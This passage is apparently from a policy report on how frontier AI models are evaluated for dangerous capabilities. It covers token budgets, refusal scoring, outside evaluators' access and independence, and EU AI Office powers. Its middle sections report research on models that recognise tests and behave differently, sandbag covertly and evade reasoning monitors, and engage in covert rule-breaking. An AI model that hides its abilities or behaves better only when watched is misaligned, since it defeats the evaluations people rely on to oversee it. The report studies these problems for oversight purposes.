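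| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget (points) | Gain from resubmitting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
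| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap, so they cannot be added together. The budget gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are imprecise, with a spread almost as large as the gains, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Still, a larger budget matters more on some benchmarks than on others. Testers already give models large budgets on SWE-Bench Pro, so doubling them raised scores very little, but on Humanity's Last Exam, models score well below their ability at the usual budget. On that benchmark, resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback and only 9.3 without it.

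Hacking is the most worrying case for a regulator. On a separate set of 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even these expensive tests did not reach the models' limits. A fixed token budget may also understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while their successors generally kept improving. A developer that uses the same budget every year could therefore miss a growing share of what its models can do.

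McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of token budgets instead of just one, which would make a claim of inability much easier to judge. A score that is still rising at the largest budget shows that the test has not reached the model's limit. If the score has levelled off, more tokens would probably not help, although a different scaffold might.

The scaffold, the software that connects a model to a test, can make an even larger difference. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the ARC Prize Foundation's results for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well models handle unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 63% with one version of the scaffold and 99% with another. Anyone who had seen only the lower score would have concluded that more than a third of the test was beyond the model.

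### How to score a refusal

Tests of dangerous capabilities contain requests that developers train models to refuse, so the tester has to decide how to score a refusal.

This choice determines whether Astra exceeds the 80% threshold on OpenAI's test of tacit laboratory knowledge. The middle row of the table is calculated from the two published scores.

| Treatment of refusals | Astra's score | Above 80%? | Likely error |
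|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 63.3% | No | Misses ability hidden by refusals |
| Left out | 86.4% | Yes | Misleads if the refused questions were harder or easier than the rest |
| Correct answers | 90.0% | Yes | Credits the model with answers it may not know |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct, which makes a false alarm more likely but a missed danger less likely. This is sensible when the result decides whether a model needs safeguards. OpenAI calls the adjusted score a "conservative upper bound", but the adjustment accounts only for refusals. The model might also have answered more of the remaining questions correctly with better elicitation, so 90% is not an upper limit on its ability.

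The adjustment also makes it harder to compare models over time. If a developer trains a new model to refuse more often, its adjusted score can rise without any gain in knowledge. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the system card, argues that the few large increases in Astra's biology scores probably arose this way. OpenAI also attributes them mostly to its safety training.

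SecureBio, which tested Astra for OpenAI, left refused questions out of the scores it reported for several knowledge tests. Another approach is to test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained not to refuse. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic reported using such versions in its 2025 tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI also used them for GPT-5, but did not say in which tests.

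Testing a helpful-only version removes most of the guesswork about refusals, though it is a slightly different model. On two of OpenAI's newer biology tests for Astra, the helpful-only version scored a little better than the standard one, but on a test of protein function it scored 0.35 against the standard version's 0.40. None of these results crossed the threshold for the Critical level, so it is unlikely that refusals alone kept Astra below the thresholds, but this does not rule out weak elicitation.

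### How often models recognise a test

Everything so far assumes the model is trying to do well. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, can make a dangerous ability look absent. To underperform only during tests, it would need to recognise when it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They showed each model records of 746 interactions, some of each kind, and asked which were tests. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Within each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's sets of models, the newest scored highest.

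These scores measure what models can work out when asked, not how often they consider the question on their own. They also depend on the method. Li and colleagues found that a set of questions chosen for one model could understate another's awareness by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models.

Evaluators read a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises, unprompted, that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% at the very high setting. The rate depends heavily on the test. It was 9.6% when OpenAI had Astra continue real coding tasks from its own staff in a simulated environment. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of about 9%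 for Claude Opus 4.7 in one of Anthropic's alignment tests. More realistic tests may therefore help, but they do not solve the problem.

### Whether awareness changes the results

The best evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior comes from experiments that change that awareness directly. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning of the model o3. The rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when Apollo removed thoughts about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when it inserted them (Apollo Research, *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art*, 2026).

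Awareness of being tested does not always explain a good result. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra took 53% fewer seriously harmful actions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. This is reassuring, but the exclusion could remove only the cases in which a model stated its suspicion.

A model's behaviour also depends on what it infers the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* measured how often Qwen3-32B complied with requests in a safety test. The compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when the model inferred that the test measured its ability to follow instructions than when it inferred that the test probed its limits. Awareness of being tested can even inflate a capability score, since a model that recognises a benchmark may try to cheat.

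Most of these findings concern how models tend to behave and do not show that models hide abilities in ordinary capability tests. But some evidence suggests they could. Apollo Research reports that researchers have seen models from 2024 strategically underperform on capability tests. Astra's accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI instructed it to do badly. When the instructions also told Astra to conceal this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the affected answers, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly. The experiment shows that Astra can hide underperformance when told to, but it does not show that Astra is inclined to do so.

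A more adversarial trial gave similar results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. The second team correctly classified only one of five models, partly because it relied too heavily on transcripts and prompting. Its most effective method was to train the models further on the kind of task in the test. This may quickly restore a skill that a model is hiding, but it can also teach the model a new one. The trial was a hard test because the first team could train the deception directly into the models.

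### Apollo's case for white-box access

Black-box access lets an evaluator see only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access extends to its internal workings. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. In May 2026, Apollo Research made a more specific argument about loss of control, one of the four risks that the Code of Practice always covers:

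1. Models increasingly recognise tests, and some behave better when they do.
2. A deceptive model that recognises a test could therefore appear safe and behave differently after release.
3. Written reasoning reveals only the awareness that a model puts into words. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found spoken awareness in 0.8% of cases, but its internal methods found unspoken awareness in 6.5%.
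4. Evaluators who want to verify claims about loss of control therefore need to see and change what happens inside the model.

At a minimum, Apollo Research wants evaluators to have access to the model's raw reasoning and internal activity, permission to train the model further, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress test awareness in its own experiments, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. Apollo links this access to the Code's requirement for state-of-the-art evaluations and suggests that official guidance could define what access the requirement involves. Apollo is itself an outside evaluator and would benefit from such a rule.

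The third step has some independent support. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied a model trained to write code slightly differently in tests than in real use. After they removed every detectable mention of testing from its reasoning, its behavior in the two settings still differed by 7 percentage points. In a smaller model, the difference was 65 points. Because these models were trained to behave this way, the result shows that someone reading a model's reasoning can miss the problem, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

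Models' awareness of being tested has also already limited what outsiders can conclude. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

White-box access may not solve the problem. Heidari and colleagues trained probes, simple statistical detectors that read a model's internal activity, on six open models. In every model, the best probe distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. But the probe's readings correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with what the models wrote about being tested. The probes may have detected awareness that the models did not mention, which would support Apollo's argument. They may also have partly detected differences in style, since mathematics problems do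 not read like everyday conversations.

When Heidari and colleagues artificially strengthened models' internal signal that they were being tested, those models mentioned being evaluated more often, so the signal has some meaning. However, strong interventions also damaged the models, and one returned empty answers. If an evaluator suppresses a model's awareness of being tested and its capability score falls, the evaluator would have to check whether the intervention had damaged the model.

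Some results on recovering hidden abilities are more promising. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared the internal activity of models when they answered honestly and when they sandbagged. Disabling the components whose connections differed most recovered some of the hidden ability and left honest performance nearly intact. But a regulator examining a new model would not know which answers were honest, as the researchers did, and would have to find the relevant components without that comparison.

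The probes in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* flagged one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms, and the testers found the results hard to trust. Internal inspection also has the same asymmetry as ordinary testing. If an intervention brings out a dangerous ability, the evaluator knows the model has it, but when probes and interventions find nothing, the ability may be absent or the evaluator may have looked in the wrong place.

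## Third-party evaluators and the limits of their access

When a developer reports that its model failed a dangerous task, an outside evaluator can check the claim by working harder to get the model to succeed or by trying a different approach. The developer largely determines how thorough this check can be, because it usually decides which model the evaluator gets, for how long, and with what information.

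### How a developer arranges an outside evaluation

Most outside evaluations so far have been voluntary. The developer chooses an evaluator, and the two sign a private contract. Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed the field as of December 2025, found that the public rarely sees the terms and that some evaluators depend on developers for funding as well as access. Some system cards do not name the evaluators, so outsiders cannot ask them what they did.

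The developer provides the evaluator with a version of the model. Testing before release can reveal a problem in time to fix it, but the developer may still be training the model, so customers may get a different version from the one tested. If the evaluator has to wait for the public release, safeguards and limits on the number of requests can hide what the model can do.

Evaluators also tend to receive little technical information, much of which they cannot verify. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), mentions one case in which OpenAI attested to METR that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement is useful, but the evaluator has to trust the developer that it is true.

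Evaluators also often have little time. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually use existing tools to find obvious weaknesses, but lack the time to design new tests, build a suitable scaffold or repeat a test that went wrong. A low score from such a short evaluation is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability.

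Finally, the contract may give the developer a say over publication, as OpenAI had over METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If developers can block unfavourable reports, the public will see mostly favourable ones, which can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Similarly, the public saw only the best of Meta's 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena.

Most evaluators in the survey by Brundage and colleagues had no special access and tested the same products that ordinary users get. Still, outside testing by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found safety problems before release, and developers then fixed them.

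### New tests, reviews and audits

An outside evaluator may run new tests, review the developer's tests or audit the whole company. System cards do not always make clear which of these took place.

New tests provide independent evidence about the model. For instance, when SecureBio gave o3 and o1 a harder version of a virology test, it found a gap between them that OpenAI's easier version had not shown. But new tests provide little evidence about how the developer reached its release decision or whether it followed its own safety policy.

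In a review, an outside evaluator examines the developer's methods and results and judges whether they support its conclusion. METR did this with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. A reviewer can cover many tests with fairly little effort and may notice that a token budget was too small. However, a reviewer cannot discover an ability that nobody tested for by reading the records.

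An audit covers the developer as an organisation. In a frontier AI audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, auditors with deep access to non-public information check the company's safety and security claims, and check its systems and practices against relevant standards. They might interview staff, examine who can access the model's weights and look at models the company uses only internally. If a developer ran a test five times and reported the best result, an auditor with access to its records might find the other four runs, but an evaluator with access only to the model would not. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that audits of this kind did not yet exist.

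They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how far an audit's conclusions depend on trusting the company:

- **AAL-1** relies heavily on information from the company and mainly concerns a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice, count METR's sabotage review among the first examples, and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, takes fewer of the company's statements on trust and looks at risk across the company. They suggest it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
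- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

The levels would help a regulator decide how much weight to give a favourable report. At AAL-1, auditors can find errors in what the company discloses, but a company that deliberately withheld a bad result might well pass the audit. An audit can also go out of date within days if the developer updates its model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to list the assumptions behind each conclusion and to withdraw the conclusion if those assumptions no longer hold.

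### What the Code of Practice requires

Appendix 3.5 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute) generally requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the provider's own staff. A provider can skip external testing if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, or if the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator.

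To use the second exception, the provider must have started looking for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified those it identified. It must also allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable, and justify the exception in its Model Report. The exception is reasonable in a field with few experts, but a provider could make it easier to qualify by offering terms that good evaluators refuse. The AI Office could guard against this by asking for the call, the terms offered and the reasons candidates were unsuitable or declined.

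A qualified evaluator must have expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models and suitable information security. It must also agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see. To be independent, it must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider and must reach its conclusions free from the provider's control.

Appendix 3.4 lists the resources that evaluation teams should receive, whether they work inside or outside the company:

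- **Access to the model**, including, "as appropriate", its written reasoning, its internal activity and a version with the fewest safeguards
- **Information**, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), relevant training data and past test results
- **Time** to design, debug, run and analyse the tests
- **Other resources**, including computing power, staff and engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that lower the score

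The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of appropriate evaluation time for most risks and methods. This is guidance, not a fixed minimum, but a provider that allowed five days for a new kind of test would be expected to explain why.

Measure 3.5 separately requires providers, after a model's release, to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market, that version's written reasoning, and the equivalent version with the fewest safeguards. Models that qualify as similarly safe are again exempt. Providers must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not train models on the evaluators' tests without permission.

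The same measure bans "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not intentionally endanger public safety, misuse confidential user data or use their findings to threaten the provider, among other restrictions. They must also follow the provider's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days after the provider learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

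These protections appear in the rules on monitoring after release, so it is unclear whether they cover an evaluator who tests a model before release. For pre-release work, Measure 7.4 requires the provider to include outside evaluators' available reports in its Model Report, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A restrictive contract could therefore keep findings from the AI Office as well as the public. The ban on retaliation also covers lawsuits and blocked accounts more clearly than the simplest form of retaliation, not inviting the evaluator back.

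The Model Report could help the AI Office notice such problems, because it must describe the access and resources that outside evaluators received. The provider can instead have the evaluators send this information directly to the AI Office, which is better because the evaluators know what they asked for and did not get.

### Three levels of access

The Code calls for "adequate" access without specifying how much. Charnock and colleagues try to make the requirement more concrete by defining three access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before it. These levels describe what an evaluator can see and do, whereas the assurance levels above describe how much confidence an audit provides.

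| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) | AL3 (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Inputs, outputs and written reasoning; versions from different stages of training; a version trained not to refuse; safety filters switched on or off | Further training on the evaluator's data; probabilities of possible outputs; control over how the model chooses its words | Full view of internal activity and the ability to change it; custom training objectives; direct access to safety filters |
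| Information | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, safeguards, and the developer's statements about its own tests | Detailed test methods and deployment settings | Full internal reports and transcripts; details of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the Code, according to Charnock and colleagues | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative than the state of the art |

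With AL1 access, an evaluator can confirm that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability. The evaluator can also use the model's written reasoning and the version trained not to refuse to help tell whether a failure was really a refusal. But no one can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so the evaluator can seldom be confident that an ability is absent.

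AL2 makes that kind of claim easier to test. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of giving the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. An evaluator who asks the question 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing the correct answer, but one who can see the model's output probabilities can read the 2% directly. This works best for short answers, because there are too many ways to complete a long task to add up their probabilities. Evaluators can also train the model further to bring out abilities that prompting misses, and look for weaknesses in the developer's tests using its description of its methods.

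At AL3, an evaluator can compare the developer's published results with its full reports and transcripts to check whether a low score reflects weak testing. The evaluator can also examine the model's internals for signs of sandbagging, though the experiments on hidden abilities show that such methods are still hard to rely on.

Charnock and colleagues call AL2 the state of the art because developers have already provided many parts of it. OpenAI, for example, has let outsiders train a model on their own data, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their safeguards. But the examples come from different projects, some from 2022 and 2023, so they do not show that any one evaluator has had every part of AL2. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, so they place AL3 beyond the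 state of the art.

AL1 matches the Code less convincingly. Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the minimum and suggest it for minor updates and low-risk models. Many minor updates may not need an outside evaluation, because they qualify as similarly safe. For a new leading model, AL1 is hard to reconcile with Appendix 3.2, which requires state-of-the-art elicitation and lists further training as an example. Outside evaluators must also follow that appendix, but they can train the model themselves only at AL2 or above. A provider that offers only AL1 would need to explain how its evaluators could meet the standard.

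The proposed levels also barely differ in evaluation length. AL1 and AL2 both list at least 20 business days, although Charnock and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that evaluators at AL1 lack the time to design their own tests. They acknowledge that they had to rely on public information about current access, that the Code is open to interpretation and that the levels will need updating. The levels are still useful as a vocabulary. A regulator would learn much more from "AL1 access for six business days" in a system card than from "external testing".

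### Independence from the companies being tested

Financial auditing shows that outsiders can examine a company's most sensitive records without making them public, but the arrangement can fail. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Despite later reforms, auditors still face conflicts of interest and a public that expects an audit to guarantee that there is no fraud. A system card that mentions third-party testing may raise similarly unrealistic expectations.

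AI evaluators have even fewer potential clients. If only 5–15 providers have the systemic-risk duties, as the Code's drafters assumed, an evaluator might have four clients that each supply a quarter of its income. Losing one after a critical report would seriously harm its finances. Working without a fee solves only part of the problem, because the evaluator still depends on providers for access to their models.

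Dependence does not always lead to favourable reports. The evaluator that Heidari and colleagues mention declined to give an alignment assessment. But readers cannot tell how often evaluators soften a finding or avoid a sensitive question, and an honest evaluator cannot easily prove that it did neither.

Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees financial auditors in the United States. Several of these researchers work for organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business if auditing became routine, although the proposals would also put tighter limits on those organisations.

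They do not settle who should pay. All providers could contribute to a fund, and a regulator could assign the evaluators. Evaluators would then depend less on favourable reports to win their next contract, but the developer would still control access unless the law or the contract required it to cooperate.

The AI Office has started to work out what independence should mean in practice. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the requirements for outside evaluators that providers engage under the Code. (It excluded the AI Act's scientific panel and experts whom the Commission appoints itself.) People from 19 organisations attended on 15 July. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, reports that the AI Office presented a proposal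 for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence.

Participants gave positive feedback but raised concerns, asked for clarifications and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The European Commission says the resulting report reflects the AI Office's current views, which may change as the field develops. The Commission chose participants partly for their experience in evaluating models, so some of them may later receive scores under a system they helped design, which is hard to avoid when so few people have the expertise.

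A scoring system could make it harder for providers to abuse the exception for cases where no suitable evaluator can be found. If several organisations score well and are available, a provider can hardly claim that it found nobody suitable. Treating any payment from a provider as financial dependence would leave few private evaluators qualified and let more providers use the exception, but ignoring payment would miss the kind of dependence that damaged financial auditing. A sensible compromise would be to base scores partly on how much of an evaluator's income comes from one provider.

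### The UK institute's loss of early access

Government evaluators do not need developers' fees, but politics can affect their access. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI for testing. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had given access to similar US organisations. This led to fears of growing protectionism among US developers.

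On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Such a policy might also explain the decision on Mythos 5.1, but the official was defending the request about the later models.

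The White House wanted US systems to be secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The concern is reasonable for models that can find software vulnerabilities, but it applies less to a friendly government's testing institute than to a general release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the administration had reversed its request. By then, the models had been on the market for almost three weeks.

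None of this necessarily breached the Code, which lets a provider choose any qualified and independent evaluator. But an experienced evaluator lost its chance to find problems before release and could do little about that. The Code's drafters, who praised AISI's technical staff, observed that the institute has no regulation to enforce. Anthropic also disclosed no outside biological testing of Mythos 5.1, so the public cannot tell whether another evaluator did any.

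### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also depend on the developer's employees, who know which results looked odd and which tests are worth repeating. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of what those employees may tell an outsider.

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

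The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they were concerned that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public does not know what information the researchers shared or what OpenAI's rules said about it, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. A company that gives evaluators deep access needs rules about confidential material, and breaking them can be serious even if the motive is good. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make other employees more cautious. An engineer who is unsure whether an answer is allowed will probably say less, and the evaluator may never find out what was left out.

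The Code offers little protection in such a case. Measure 3.5 protects outside evaluators but not the employees who speak to them. Measure 8.3 lists not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to "competent authorities" as a sign of a healthy company culture, but METR is a private organisation, not an authority. Developers and evaluators could prevent some disputes by agreeing in writing what staff may discuss. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a liaison to coordinate the evaluation, which would make responsibilities clearer. But if all information had to pass through the liaison, the company could control what the evaluator hears.

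### Evaluators inside the company

Placing evaluators inside the company would give them more regular contact with its work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports this idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which outlines legislation for leading developers that would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories.

An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training instead of receiving a nearly finished version a few days before release. The evaluator could see tests the developer ran but did not report, and examine models the developer uses internally and never sells. This would make some forms of selective reporting much harder and give the evaluator more time to learn how the developer's systems work.

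Evaluators embedded in a company may come to share its staff's assumptions, and may hesitate to delay a release that their colleagues have worked on for months. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about excessive self-certification and deference to a manufacturer. To remain independent, an embedded evaluator would need an employer other than the developer, the right to report to a regulator without the company's approval, and probably a limited term at each company.

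### Developers' objections

Developers have good reason to worry about security. Evaluators who can see a model's output probabilities may be able to work out details of its size and structure, and a version trained not to refuse could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally pass on know-how.

Charnock and colleagues argue that existing safeguards can make these risks manageable. Evaluators can work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, use accounts that expire, and read the most sensitive documents on site. Secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments, may eventually help too. The argument is convincing for AL2, since developers have already provided many parts of that access. It is weaker for AL3, because nobody had tested such an arrangement on a closed model when Charnock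 and colleagues wrote.

Companies often invite outside assessments that the law does not require, but this is weak evidence that the benefits of wider access outweigh the drawbacks. Companies have mostly volunteered for short tests with limited access, and may not find deeper ones worth the trouble.

The next objection is that outside evaluations cause delay and take up the time of engineers and security staff. Twenty business days is a long time in this industry, where Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 only three weeks apart. A developer can reduce the delay by letting evaluators prepare their tests on an earlier version and repeat the most important ones on the final model. The developer also benefits, because evaluators with more time and information are less likely to raise a false alarm.

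A company that pays these costs is at a disadvantage if its competitors do not. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour wide participation, which would also make developers easier to compare. The Code achieves this only among its signatories.

Developers can also complain about duplicated work. The same model may face similar biological tests from its developer, a private evaluator, CAISI and AISI. The Code partly addresses this complaint by not requiring providers to repeat assessments that are still appropriate, and by encouraging them to share evaluation methods. But evaluators who all use the same method may all miss the same thing. An outside evaluator could re-run a small sample of the developer's tests to check the reported scores, and spend most of its limited time on tests that the developer did not design.

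## What regulators can demand and test for themselves

When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access, the institute could do little, because it tests models only with developers' agreement. The EU's AI Office has legal powers to obtain evidence, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce them. The powers escalate from reading what a provider sends to testing the model directly:

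| Step | What the AI Office gets | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report (Measure 7.3 of the Code) | Results and methods of the provider's evaluations, with sample outputs | Signatories |
| Further records (Measure 10.1 of the Code) | Detailed descriptions of tests, key decisions and reasons for choosing methods | Signatories, on request |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Documents the Act requires, and anything else needed to assess compliance | All providers of general-purpose models |
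| Structured dialogue (Article 92) | Explanations of internal testing and safeguards | Providers whose model the AI Office may evaluate |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Access to the model itself | The same |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Changes to the provider's practices, or the model's removal from the market | All providers of general-purpose models |

The AI Office starts with informal conversations. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for when these are not enough. Providers are probably more open in these talks than in a formal investigation, but the public learns very little about what the AI Office asked or accepted.

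### What the Model Report contains

Measure 7.3 requires signatories to report all evaluation results relevant to understanding a model's systemic risks. They must describe the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, and compare the scores with human baselines (where they exist) and across model versions and test settings. These requirements cover much of what developers leave out of their system cards. But the measure does not specify how detailed the description of elicitation must be, so a signatory could try to satisfy it with a sentence as general as the one in OpenAI's system card for Astra.

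The AI Office should receive the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it supplies an interim version first. The interim version has to justify why the risks are acceptable and describe any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but it does not have to include the evaluation results or the samples. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office sees how its developer tested it.

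Signatories must send the report unredacted unless national security laws that apply to them require redactions. This exception may matter most for American developers' tests of weapons knowledge and hacking, where the evidence is most sensitive and the public version has the least detail.

### What five samples can reveal

Measure 7.3 also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation. Officials can use these to look for problems that aren't visible in a score, such as refusals counted as inability, answers cut off by a token limit, or correct answers marked wrong.

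Five samples are enough to find only very common problems. If a share d of the items is defective, the chance that n random samples include at least one defective item follows the same formula as repeated attempts at a task:

1 − (1 − d)^n

If 10% of items are defective, five samples have a 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, chance of including at least one defective item. The AI Office needs 29 samples to raise that chance to 95%, because 0.9^n first falls below 0.05 when n is 29.

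| Share of items that are defective | Chance that five samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 50% | 97% | 5 |

Five clean samples are weak reassurance, because at the usual 95% confidence level they are compatible with defects in as many as 45% of the items. The formula slightly overstates the number of samples needed for a short test, because each item checked leaves fewer unchecked. If six questions on a 60-question test are defective, 23 samples are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

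Some real problems would be easy to find this way. The gap between Astra's two published scores on OpenAI's tacit knowledge test implies that it refused about 27% of the questions, so five sampled answers would include at least one refusal about 80% of the time. A fault that affects several tests is even easier to find. If a token limit spoiled 10% of the answers on each of eight biology tests, the 40 sampled answers would include at least one spoiled answer about 98.5% of the time.

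The calculation assumes that the checker recognises every defect they see. That is a safe assumption for a refusal or an empty answer, but faulty answer keys are much harder to spot, as SWE-bench Verified and TheoPhysEval showed. An official without a background in virology might read a wrongly marked answer and not notice the error.

Transcripts can also be too long for anyone to read. In the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, a run could use up to 30 million tokens, which is many millions of words. To search 29 transcripts of that length, the AI Office would need software, probably including other AI models, and would have to check how reliably that software finds problems.

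The provider also draws the samples itself, and the AI Office cannot directly check whether they are random. The Office could solve this fairly easily by asking for a numbered list of every item and attempt, choosing numbers at random and requesting the matching transcripts. The same list would show how many attempts the provider made, although a provider could still leave an entire run off it.

Measure 7.3 lets the AI Office ask for more, and the signatory must then provide "a sufficiently large number" of random samples. The Code does not define this number, but officials could use the table to set it. If they decide that defects in more than 5% of the items would change their view of a result, they should ask for 59 samples. They could save work by reading five from every test and asking for more only where a score is close to a danger threshold or something looks odd.

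### Requests for records and information

Measure 10.1 gives the AI Office a second source of evidence. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and their reasons for choosing particular methods. These records can help officials find out whether a provider set its danger threshold before or after seeing the score, since this may not be clear from a Model Report.

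The measure does not list complete transcripts or results from discarded runs, and the AI Office cannot obtain them if the provider never saved them. However, the International Network's guide advises evaluators to keep full logs, so the AI Office could treat missing logs as evidence that the provider's methods fell short of published good practice.

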